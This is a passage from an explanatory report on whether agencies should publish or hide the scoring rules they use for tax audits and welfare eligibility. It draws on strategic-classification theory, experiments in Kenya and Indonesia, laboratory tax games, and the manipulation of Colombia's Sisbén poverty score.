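Tax audits can rarely meet this condition. The IRS audited about half of one per cent of the returns for 2014, so hiding the rule can have moved at most that share of people from unaudited to audited. To meet the condition, a published rule would then have to give the wrong answer on fewer than about one return in 400. Far more returns than that contain errors that no audit finds. The IRS therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether secrecy helps or hurts.

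In simulations, hiding the rule sometimes reduced accuracy a lot even when people had a very good idea of the rule. With artificial data and a single score, the loss levelled off at about 30 percentage points, although people's estimates were almost exactly right. People in the model raise their scores by exactly as much as they think they need, so a slight underestimate wastes the whole effort. People who left themselves a margin for error would presumably do better.

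Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper and simulated how applicants would respond. When applicants knew the rule, a model designed to withstand gaming nearly matched the 84 per cent accuracy of an ordinary model when nobody gamed it. When each applicant had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. With 4,096 results, it was still about 4 points lower. People with few connections on the site did worst. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was refused as a result.

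The key assumption is that the agency hides its rule but still designs it for people who can see it, which is why the hidden cut-off of 60 went wrong. If the agency knows how people will respond to secrecy, it can allow for this, which largely removes the problem, as Ghalme and colleagues also show. The IRS is in a fairly good position to do so. It fits DIF to random audits of returns whose filers were already guessing at the formula, so the weights reflect how people behave when the formula is secret. Taxpayers also have much less to learn from than the simulated borrowers, since few know anyone who has been audited, and the IRS keeps the score secret even after an audit. A large tax-preparation firm would have more to learn from.

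### Hiding part of the rule

An agency can also release some information about its rule and withhold the rest. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The agency then names a set of possible rules that includes the real one. People rule out the others and change their inputs if the increase in their chance of approval is worth the effort and expense.

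One of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, shows how much people's beliefs about the cut-off can matter. Only people with 95 points or more deserve approval, but anyone will pay for up to 50 points if that makes approval certain. The best published cut-off is 100, and it wrongly approves everyone from 50 to 95, an error of 45 per cent. If the agency instead keeps that cut-off secret, people might think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 90 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 100. Someone with 92 points then won't pay for 8 more to remove the small risk of refusal, but someone with 96 will pay for the last 4. Every decision is now right, but everyone between 45 and 90 has paid to reach 90 and been refused. A government department might hesitate to adopt a policy that encourages nearly half the population to waste money.

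Vague information can also have no effect on behaviour, or the same effect as exact information. In the example where anyone can gain 10 points, people might think the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in some range. If the range is at least 10 points wide, nobody raises their score, because each extra point adds too little to their chance of approval. If it is narrower, everyone who can reach the top of the range does so. The agency would get the same perfect result by announcing a range from 52 to 60 as by publishing the cut-off of 60.

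Cohen and colleagues also find that publishing the exact rule always gives the fewest wrongful refusals, because deserving people know what they have to do. Keeping the rule fully secret never gives more wrongful approvals than publishing it. A secret tax formula therefore tends to lead to more audits of honest people and fewer missed cheats than a public one. An agency that counts only the tax it recovers has more reason to prefer secrecy than one that also counts the trouble it causes honest people.

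These results assume a single score, a cost that grows steadily with each point, and beliefs that everyone shares and the agency knows. The last assumption is the weakest for taxes and benefits. A claimant who fills in one form and an accountant who files a thousand returns will not have the same beliefs, and the IRS would have to survey them to learn what they believe.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) assign no probabilities to the rules the agency might be using. A regulator limits how vague the agency can be, and people change their inputs only if doing so guarantees approval under every possible rule. Accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate level of vagueness. On one artificial data set, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with a fully published rule designed to resist gaming, and 99.2 per cent when the agency announced three possible rules and used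 one of them.

They also proved that hiding only the cut-off has a limited effect. People who know the weights and a range for the cut-off behave as if they knew the whole rule but gaming were harder. Proposals to publish a model's weights and withhold its cut-off would therefore make gaming somewhat harder, but people would still know which inputs to change.

All of this depends on people preparing for the worst case. That may be reasonable for a student who might face either of two exam papers. But tax evaders by definition accept some risk of an audit, so the model probably overestimates how much vagueness would deter them.

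### Learning from old rules

People may also learn about a hidden rule from earlier rules. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider an agency that handles one person at a time and may change its rule after each person. If the current rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The most recent of these gets a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. γ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when people have longer memories.

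They then ask how many mistakes the agency could make in the worst case. With published rules the answer is roughly *k*ₒᵤₜ × *L*. Here *k*ₒᵤₜ is the largest number of different profiles that one person could present, and *L* measures how complicated the possible rules are. With hidden rules the limit they prove is, ignoring smaller terms:

*k*ₒᵤₜ × *L* × *k*ᵢₙ / (1 − γ)

The new factor *k*ᵢₙ is the largest number of different kinds of people who could all present the same profile. If 20 kinds of people can look alike and γ is 0.9, the limit on mistakes is 200 times higher than with published rules. The agency may make far fewer mistakes than the limit allows, but Shao and colleagues show that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some situations.

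Secrecy harms the agency here because people keep adapting to rules it has already dropped, and it then draws the wrong conclusions from their behaviour. The proof also assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly, that the agency doesn't choose its rules at random, and that it learns the right answer after every case. University admissions come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, since many universities publish past cut-offs and later see how their students do. The IRS has never published an old DIF formula and learns the right answer only for the few returns it audits, so the result gives little reason to expect DIF's secrecy to backfire.

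### Publication as an incentive

In the models so far, any change of inputs counts as gaming. But some changes are improvements, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, ask when these improvements make publication worthwhile. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented people and looks at two features. One is causal, such as training that makes a person more productive. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows about it can imitate it with almost no effort. While the algorithm is secret, applicants know about the causal feature but not the correlated one.

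Publication ruins the second feature, because everybody copies it. Talented applicants then have to invest more in the causal feature to stand out. The firm can gain in two ways:

1. If training is much cheaper for talented people, only they invest enough, and the firm can tell the two groups apart.
2. If it is only slightly cheaper for them, both groups invest. The firm can't distinguish them, but it still gains if training raises productivity by enough.

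A firm may have more reason to publish its rule when the easily copied feature is a good predictor. While the rule is secret, the firm can use that feature to identify talented applicants, so they have little reason to train. Applicants usually prefer secrecy in the cases where the firm prefers publication, because publication leads them to do extra training.

For taxes, the causal feature would have to make returns more accurate and be easier for honest people to adopt, such as keeping receipts or taking payments that a bank reports. But DIF scores the figures on the return, not whether the filer has receipts to support them. Publishing it would reveal which figures look suspicious, while the score would still give people little credit for better records. The argument for publishing would be stronger for a score that rewarded independently verified income, because complying might be the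 easiest way to improve that score.

### Deterrence

A tax agency wants to predict who has cheated, but it also wants people to pay without an audit, so the best rule for prediction may not be the best deterrent.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses an analogy between speeding and school tests to compare announced and unannounced enforcement. Suppose a town has ten roads and enough police for one. Speeding on a road is worth $20 to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the police keep their location secret, the expected fine on each road is $10, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their location, drivers at least slow down on that road. If the fine is $300 instead, the expected fine under secrecy is $30, so drivers obey the limit on all ten roads and secrecy is better.

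Secrecy therefore works on people who are easy to deter, but announcements work better on those who are not. Lazear makes the same point about schools, arguing that the teacher should announce exactly what the test will cover when pupils find learning hard.

Taken literally, this favours announcing tax checks. If one return in 200 is audited, random secret checks would deter a cheat who weighs only expected gains and losses if the penalty were 200 times the gain, and ordinary tax penalties are far smaller. The IRS in effect already announces its enforcement on wages, because everyone knows that employers report them, and Americans report their wages almost perfectly.

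But unlike the drivers in the example, who have no reason to switch roads, taxpayers can move a false claim from one line to another, as the firms in Ecuador did when they raised their declared costs. People also seem to comply more than the arithmetic predicts, perhaps because they overestimate their chances of being audited or think they should pay.

An agency can also announce where it will look without revealing how it scores anyone. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that if police want to minimise crime, the best policy can include short, random periods of intense policing. Concentrating checks on one group deters that group, even when spreading the same number of checks across everyone would deter nobody. A tax agency could pick a few trades at random each year and tell them to expect many more audits. It would then have to leave other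 trades almost unaudited, which might be hard to defend.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models another way that deliberate vagueness can work. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the pay formula is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer instead commits to choosing at random between two formulas, each rewarding a different task more heavily, a worker who dislikes risk will do some of both, because they don't know which task will pay more.

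Ederer and colleagues prove that a public formula is better if any one of three things is true:

- The worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier.
- The worker doesn't mind risk enough to balance the two tasks.
- The employer doesn't particularly need both tasks done together.

Taxpayers have private knowledge, since they know which of their figures are easiest to pad. Many probably also dislike risk, though habitual evaders may not. The third point is a problem for the argument, because the Treasury has no special need for taxpayers to be equally honest on every line. A dollar of tax lost through false expenses costs it the same as a dollar lost through hidden income.

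The employer in this model also has to pay workers more to accept an uncertain formula, which discourages needless vagueness. A tax agency doesn't have to compensate taxpayers for uncertainty, so it can choose more secrecy than would be good for everyone. Honest people bear the worry, which doesn't appear in the agency's accounts.

### Giving less weight to what people can change

An agency that publishes its rule can also make gaming less worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik study a designer who sees a figure *x* and wants to estimate η, the figure that the person would have reported with no incentive to manipulate it. The designer's estimate is β*x* plus a constant, so β is the weight on the figure. People respond by reporting:

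*x* = η + *m*βγ

Here γ is a person's ability or willingness to game, and *m* measures how easy the figure is to manipulate. A higher weight leads people to inflate the figure more, which makes it less informative about η.

In an illustration by Frankel and Kartik, a naive designer fits the model to data from before anyone gamed it and gets a weight of 1. When people respond, she collects new data and refits, repeating this until the weight stabilizes at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that she should then commit to a lower weight than the one that best fits the data, say 0.6. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.7 barely reduces accuracy on the existing data, because 0.7 fits them best, but it reduces gaming and so improves the data.

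Their equations also show how much this reduces error. If gaming ability is unrelated to η and the refitted weight is 0.7, the best weight is about 0.61. On a scale where ignoring the figure gives an average squared error of 1, the naive weight gives 0.87, the refitted weight 0.30 and the best weight 0.27. Most of the improvement comes from refitting on recent data, which the IRS does, though slowly. Deliberately using less weight than the data support reduces the remaining error by about a tenth. A field experiment in Kenya has tested a rule that allows for manipulation in a similar way.

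Once people game less, the figure becomes more informative, and the new data support raising its weight to about 0.76. The designer has to resist doing so, because gaming would return. An agency could commit itself to the lower weight by publishing the weights or fixing them in regulations.

The advice is different for a secret formula, because a lower weight reduces gaming only if people learn about it, whether the agency publishes the rule or somebody works it out. If taxpayers don't know how much DIF depends on their expenses, cutting that weight will not change what they claim, and the IRS would only lose information.

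## Experiments in which people could respond to a rule

Most of these models require assumptions about how much effort or money it takes people to change an input, and what people do when they can only guess at the rule. Economists have run experiments on both questions, but none of these used a real audit formula.

### Paying people in Kenya to act like high earners

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight report a field experiment that ran in Nairobi in 2019 and January 2020. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded how each person used the phone, including the number and timing of calls and texts. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so their app instead made weekly payments based on a formula that estimated a characteristic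 of each person, such as income.

Participants received a flat payment in some weeks, so their behavior in those weeks showed their natural habits. The economists fitted an ordinary formula to these data with LASSO, a form of regression that drops the least useful inputs. Under the formula for income, participants received a fixed sum plus 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each text received, minus 0.395 cents for each text sent.

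In other weeks, Björkegren and colleagues measured the manipulation costs by offering randomly chosen people money to change a single habit, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for every call received. They assumed that changing a habit by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*². If the rule pays β per unit, the person gains β*d* − ½*cd*², which is largest when *d* = β/*c*. They could therefore calculate *c* from the size of the response to a known payment.

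The estimates of *c* were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.480 for outgoing calls. At those values, someone of ordinary ability who knew the income formula would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035) and make about 1.3 more calls (0.625/0.480). The assumption about costs held up fairly well, since responses were roughly proportional to the payment, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

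As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences in people's ability to game. People at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as those at the 10th, so a low number of texts might indicate either a high income or skill at gaming.

The robust rule allows for this. An ordinary regression picks the weights that best predict the right payment *y* from natural habits *x*. Björkegren and colleagues instead picked the weights that would predict best after people had responded, by minimising the average of

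(*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*))²

where α is the fixed sum, and *c* varies from person to person. The robust formula for income cut the deduction for texts sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and dropped texts received. It added a deduction of 0.121 cents for evening texts, and still paid 0.542 cents for each outgoing call.

In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary or the robust rule, and either hid or revealed it. When the rule was hidden, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When it was revealed, they also saw a plain-language version of the formula and a calculator with sliders. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

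| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 points). Replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a public robust one raised error by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points). Secrecy reduced error by $0.86 for the ordinary rule and $0.42 for the robust rule, so the price of opacity (hidden error minus public error) was negative for both. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported similar increases of 23 and 8 per cent, using three characteristics and far fewer observations.

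People also tried to game the hidden rules, but they were bad at guessing what the rules rewarded. Participants who wanted to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though these shifts were small enough to be due to chance. Across all the hidden rules, 61 per cent of the estimated shifts were in the wrong direction, whereas 75 per cent were in the right direction when people could see the rule.

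Wrong guesses about a hidden rule did little harm in this experiment, though they did a lot in the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues. The ordinary rule had an error of $3.78 when it was hidden, compared with $3.66 in the weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behavior.

A determined person can do better than these participants did. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to test a lender's secret formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

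### How far the Kenyan figures carry

The 23 per cent figure is probably too high for a typical rule. The online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), explains that the economists chose characteristics partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, which favours rules that are easy to game. Some of the characteristics were also measures of phone use, such as how many texts the person had sent in their first week. A formula for predicting that number will rely on texts, which are among the easiest things to change.

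For income alone, revealing the ordinary rule raised the error by only 13 cents, well within the range of chance. But the rule had little accuracy to lose, because phone habits explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income. Even when hidden, it was hardly better than paying everyone the same amount.

People also exploited the ordinary rules much less than the cost estimates implied. The model predicted an error of $7.78 once those rules were public, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. Such a forecast could be useful to an agency because it can be made without publishing the formula, though the agency would have to measure how people change each input.

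A tax agency can't pay people to falsify their returns, but it could ask well-informed people how hard each entry is to change. Björkegren and colleagues tried something similar by asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to payments for different phone habits. The answers correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured difficulty of changing each habit. Even so, a robust income rule built from these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement. The guesses didn't help with intelligence, the other characteristic they tested this way.

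They also simulated two simpler remedies. Leaving out the inputs that were easiest to manipulate made rules harder to game but discarded useful information. Refitting an ordinary rule each time people adapted brought its performance close to the robust rule's after about four rounds, but then it got worse again. An agency that conducted new random audits every three years, as the IRS once did, would need about 12 years for four rounds.

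### A television question in Indonesia

The Kenyans could not lie to the app, so they had to change what they did. Indonesian households, by contrast, report their own possessions to the government. Few have verifiable income records, so about every three years interviewers ask poorer households about their homes and belongings. The government predicts each household's income from the answers and uses the prediction to decide who gets cash transfers, health insurance and other benefits. It explains in local meetings that the answers affect benefits, but only a few officials in Jakarta know the formula.

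Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to vary the questions in the 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. They randomly assigned questions to each of the 34 provinces. In some provinces the form asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the others it asked how many rooms the house had. Separately, it asked either how many active SIM cards the household had or whether it had a modern toilet. The government left these extra questions out of the formula, but households had no way of knowing that.

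About six months later, a national survey of more than 250,000 households asked all four questions everywhere. Where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15 per cent less likely to report owning one. The difference had disappeared a year later. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

To check whether people had really gone without televisions, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a survey of retailers. Sales had not fallen in the provinces with the television question. The researchers estimate that at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported ownership was a change in reporting. Phone companies' records also showed no fall in SIM cards, though that estimate is less precise.

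Some households apparently hid their televisions from the survey, even though it had no connection with benefits and the agencies that award them cannot see who gave which answers. The experiment doesn't measure how many households lied on the census itself, where they had more to gain. It is also unclear why only televisions had an effect. Difficulty of hiding could explain why rooms had none, but not why SIM cards had none, since they are easier to hide than a television.

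The formula was secret throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of knowing that an input might count. This knowledge changed some answers, even though the television question carried no weight. It is easy to guess that owning a television makes a household look richer, but few people would guess that sending fewer texts makes a phone user look richer, and in Kenya most guesses were wrong. Secrecy therefore seems to protect an input mainly when people can't guess which way it counts. Many taxpayers probably suspect that unusually large deductions attract attention, so hiding the formula may protect those entries less than it protects obscure ones.

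The lack of any effect on sales is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing a formula. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that a household that fully understood the formula would lose about 15 cents in benefits for each extra dollar it consumed. That is a large incentive, and people may have ignored it because the formula was secret and complicated. Colombia's poverty score is a better test of whether secrecy mattered, because its formula became known.

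### Laboratory tax games

In a laboratory tax game, each player receives an income and decides how much of it to report. Players pay tax on what they report, face some chance of an audit, and pay a fine if the audit finds unreported income. They usually play many rounds and keep the money they have left.

In the simplest games, an agency audits every player with the same probability. In others, it bases audits on what people report, as real agencies do, for instance by comparing each person with their peers. Suppose five players each earn 100, and the agency audits anyone who reports well below the average of the other four. It would audit a player who reported 60 while the others reported 100, but it would audit nobody if all five reported 60.

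The players would gain by underreporting together, but each takes the risk that the others will report honestly. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Players who know the rule still don't know how likely an audit is, because that depends on what everyone else reports.

The economists James Alm and Michael McKee tested a rule like this in *Tax Compliance as a Coordination Game* (2004). Players who could not talk to each other had trouble coordinating on low reports, and communication made it easier. Real taxpayers can't discuss their returns with everyone in their trade, but a preparer with thousands of clients can make all of those clients' returns look alike.

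DIF differs somewhat from the laboratory rule because the IRS fits it to random audits, which would reveal the overstatement if every plumber inflated her vehicle costs. The newer unsupervised models are closer to that rule, and more vulnerable when a whole trade shifts its reporting in the same direction.

In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee studied what happens when players know in advance whether they will be audited. Players who expected an audit reported more of their income, but those who knew they would not be audited reported less, and overall compliance fell.

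Such a fall is likely when audits are rare. If the agency audits one person in ten, each audited person has to improve nine times as much as each unaudited person declines to offset the decline. If it audits one in 200, as the IRS roughly did for 2014 returns, the improvement has to be 199 times as large.

A published formula with a fixed cut-off would give people similar knowledge. Publishing DIF would give them less, because the agency works down a ranked list and a classifier then rejects some of the returns. A taxpayer with a very low score would learn that she was fairly safe, but one with a high score could not be certain of an audit. Even the low-scoring taxpayer would be safe only while her changes kept the score low, whereas a player who knows there will be no audit can report anything.

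Publishing the overall audit rate is a smaller step. *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication and Tax Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 2004) used an IRS-funded laboratory game to study how information about audits affects people who were not audited. In the version published in 2009, *Getting the Word Out*, the effect of news about past audits depended on whether players already knew the audit rate. The researchers recommended that tax agencies announce their audit rates in advance.

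### Why uncertainty helps in some games and not in others

Suppose a player who underreports ends up with a satisfaction of *U* if nobody checks and *V* if an audit catches them. With an audit probability *p*, the expected result is:

(1 − *p*)*U* + *pV*

Only the average value of *p* matters here, so a player who thinks the audit rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent should behave like one who knows it is 10 per cent. Vagueness changes behaviour only if people dislike unknown odds for their own sake or misjudge the average. If the true rate is 5 per cent, announcing it will tend to reduce compliance among people who imagined 15 per cent and increase it among those who imagined 1 per cent.

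The effect of uncertainty also seems to depend on what the taxes pay for. In an earlier game by Alm, Jackson and McKee, *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992), players were unsure about the tax rate, the fine or the audit rate. Uncertainty raised compliance when the taxes bought nothing for the group, but lowered it when they paid for something that all the players shared. Perhaps people who see tax as a contribution to a common fund are less willing to pay when they don't know the terms.

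People can also be uncertain under a public rule if their risk depends on what others do. Fangfang Tan and Andrew Yim compared two announced rules in an experiment first circulated as *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* and published in a later version in 2014. Under one rule, players knew their probability of being audited. Under the other, they knew only the maximum number of audits, so their risk depended on how many others made suspicious reports. Players complied more under the second rule when it was hard to predict what others would do, and about equally under both rules when it was easy. A tax agency could therefore announce how many audits it plans in each trade and still leave people unsure of their chances of being audited.

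These results may not hold for ordinary taxpayers. When British researchers ran a tax game with students, employees and self-employed people, the students evaded more and reacted more strongly to the game's conditions. The other two groups mostly reported honestly whatever the conditions. When the researchers removed every mention of tax from the instructions, compliance fell by half in all three groups. Many players seem to have acted on their existing habits of honesty or their caution about tax.

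### How the experiments compare with real audits

| Setting | What people know | What they can gain | What they risk by gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Only the target, or the whole formula | Up to about $10 a week | Wasted effort |
| Indonesia | The questions, but not the formula | Possible benefits in future years | Perhaps a check on their belongings |
| Laboratory tax games | Often the audit rate and the fine | Small cash payments | A fine out of their winnings |
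| US tax returns scored by DIF | Neither the inputs nor the weights | Often thousands of dollars | Back tax, interest and penalties |

Some of these differences suggest that the experiments understate how much people would game a formula that a tax agency published. Taxpayers have more money at stake than the Kenyan participants, they have months to plan, and they often have paid advisers. Many can also report a different figure without changing what they do.

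Other differences work in the opposite direction. The Kenyan app invited people to act like high earners and gave them a calculator to help, so gaming was neither dishonest nor risky. A tax agency probably wouldn't provide a calculator, though a software company might. False entries on a tax return can lead to penalties, and the British results suggest that many people won't make them even in a game. The Kenyan percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on tax audits, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate it.

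No comparable experiment appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026 to fill this gap, and the latest versions of the Kenyan study reanalyse the data from 2019 and 2020. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) is theoretical and makes much the same argument as Cofone and Strandburg. The Kenyan experiment shows a way to measure how hard each input is to manipulate, but nobody seems to have done this for the lines of a tax return.

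## What people did when formulas became known

Agencies have sometimes disclosed all or part of a rule to people with far more at stake than the players in an experiment. Economists have used the agencies' records to study how those people responded. Because nobody randomized who learned the rule, causes are harder to establish than in the Kenya experiment, but the records cover millions of real benefit claims and tax returns.

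### How gaming shows up in the records

Most of these studies look for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Poverty has no natural break at any particular score, so if a government helps households with 47 points or fewer, about as many households should have 48 points as 47, unless somebody is responding to the cut-off.

Suppose a benefit office scores a group of households, the formula leaks, and the office then scores a similar group.

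| Score | Households before the leak | Households after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 300 | 320 |
| 46 | 300 | 350 |
| 47 (last score that qualifies) | 300 | 400 |
| 48 | 300 | 180 |
| 49 | 300 | 250 |
| 50 | 300 | 300 |

After the leak there are 170 extra households at 45 to 47 points and 170 too few at 48 and 49, so about 170 households probably moved across the cut-off. The break in the counts between 47 and 48 has grown from zero to 220. Real counts are bumpier than this, so researchers usually fit one smooth line to the counts below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

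A break is good evidence that someone responded, but it doesn't show how. A household may have hidden its television, sold it, or paid a clerk to change the form. The method also misses anyone who moves well past the cut-off, since a household that lowers its score from 60 to 30 doesn't add to the bunching near 47. And it only works with a fixed cut-off. A ranking system such as DIF doesn't have one, so taxpayers could game it on a large scale without bunching at any score.

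### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombia began scoring poorer households with a system called Sisbén, mainly to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked roughly two dozen questions, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but municipal officials decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers.

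Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied what happened to these scores, using records for about 18 million people in towns and cities. Their web appendix prints the whole formula, which adds up points for 14 characteristics. Here it is for an invented family:

| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Main earner finished primary school and is self-employed without social security; household members over 11 average five years of schooling | 6.44 |
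| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, up to three basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Household | Some children, under 60 per cent of members employed, two people to a room, income per person 36 per cent of the minimum wage | 7.00 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 48.15 |

The family's score is just over a point too high to qualify for the insurance. The formula puts incomes into bands, and one band ends at 35 per cent of the minimum wage. If the form gave the family's income as 34 per cent instead of 36, the score would fall by 1.35 points to 46.80 and the family would qualify. An interviewer can see the walls and the floor, but a self-employed person's income is much harder to check.

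Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. In an earlier version of their study, Camacho and Conover (2010) estimated the break in the distribution of scores at 47 for each year, in percentage points of that year's interviews. From 1994 to 1997 it never exceeded 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. For comparison, if interviews were spread evenly over the scale, each point would contain about 1 per cent of them.

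Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations:

- The formula might naturally produce more scores just below 47. They worked out how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no jump there.
- Colombia had a deep recession in 1999, when output fell by 4.2 per cent. But a recession would shift the whole distribution, without creating a break at exactly 47. They also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no benefits to gain, and found no break.
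- Officials might have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer areas stayed roughly the same, though.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have been poor in ways the formula did not measure, in which case changing their scores did some good. Camacho and Conover raise this possibility but cannot test it.

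### Who changed the scores

Much of the evidence implicates officials. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews recorded on the same day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half the people in the 1993 household survey, and 91 per cent had interviews dated after 1997.

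Some recorded scores were very unlikely to have come from the formula. Nearly every answer adds points with four decimal places, so the total is almost never a whole number, yet four municipalities recorded whole-number scores, all below the cut-off. In eight others, thousands of families scored exactly zero.

Clerks could also lower many scores at once by overstating the current minimum wage, which they had to type into the program at one stage. An entry 10 per cent too high would lower the invented family's income from 36 to 33 per cent of the minimum wage, and the family would qualify with no change to its answers. Differences in this figure affected about 450,000 households in 720 municipalities. Some of these differences were surely typing errors or out-of-date figures.

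Winning votes seems to have been one motive. Before the pamphlet, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to get benefits, and municipalities held unusually large numbers of interviews before the mayoral elections. Once people learned that they needed a low score, a low score became the more valuable favour. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post. The winner of a mayoral race finished about 18 percentage points ahead of the runner-up on average. Where the previous race had been nearly tied, the break at 47 was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger than where the margin had been average. The effect is modest and estimated from only 132 observations. But it appeared in the six months before an election and not in the preceding months or a year earlier, as one would expect if officials were trading scores for votes.

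Households probably cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children, and cite research by Bottia, Cardona and Medina on manipulation by individuals under the second version of Sisbén. The 415,000 people with near-identical answers are about a seventh of the estimated three million, and nobody knows who changed the records of most of the others. An interviewer who understated one family's income as a kindness, or for a small bribe, would leave the same record as a family that lied.

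The formula also reached officials at about the time that the public was learning how much the score mattered, so part of the increase in cheating may have come from greater demand for low scores. Officials had always had the program and could have used trial and error before 1997 to find answers that produced low scores, though the pamphlet made cheating easier.

Colombia's experience is a poor test of full publication because the people who received the pamphlet also handled the forms. A journalist or a rejected applicant with the same table could have used it to check suspicious scores. According to the published version's appendix, the breaks were smaller in municipalities with more newspaper readers and community organisations, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

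### Sisbén since 2003

Colombia replaced the formula in 2003 and kept the new one secret. A 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, in Bogotá, concluded that the new system, Sisbén II, was more resistant to manipulation. But at the same time, the government had also dropped reported income from the score, limited interviews during election campaigns, set up a central database and inspected municipalities more closely. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

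Secrecy did not stop the problem completely. The main input in Sisbén II was the official rating of the family's neighbourhood or home, from poorest to richest, and this rating also showed signs of manipulation. People can guess that a poorer rating helps without seeing the formula. The policy note describes replacing the formula regularly as the most important protection, because officials, interviewers and families all learn to get round an old one.

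Sisbén III, introduced in 2011, let each programme set its own cut-off. By 2016 these ranged from 23 to 57 points, so people no longer all wanted to get below the same score. Yet the share of registered people scoring under 50 rose while measured poverty fell, according to *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma. The planning department concluded that it needed a better measure of income and more checks on what people reported. The trend may reflect gaming, but a score based on possessions and housing can also diverge from a poverty measure based on income.

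Sisbén IV, the current version, predicts how much a household can earn and puts it in one of four groups, from extreme poverty to neither poor nor vulnerable. Municipal offices still collect the answers, but the planning department now processes them and compares them with more than 30 public and private databases, including pension, health and credit records. An early round of checks flagged 653,000 cases, among them people with apparently high incomes and people listed elsewhere as dead. Anyone who doesn't resolve an inconsistency within six months can lose benefits.

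When Karisma asked for the variables and the studies behind them, the department refused. It argued that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information and so endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country".

In *Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos*, also written for Karisma, Lopez-Solano (2023) traces this argument to a 2003 government study. That study warned that a known formula makes the score much more vulnerable, but gave no references for the foreign experience it mentioned. It also named municipal authorities as the ones manipulating the system. The secrecy harms families, who cannot find out why they were put in a particular group or argue that the rules are wrong. Lopez-Solano wants the government to publish the rules and definitions and explain them in terms that poor people can use.

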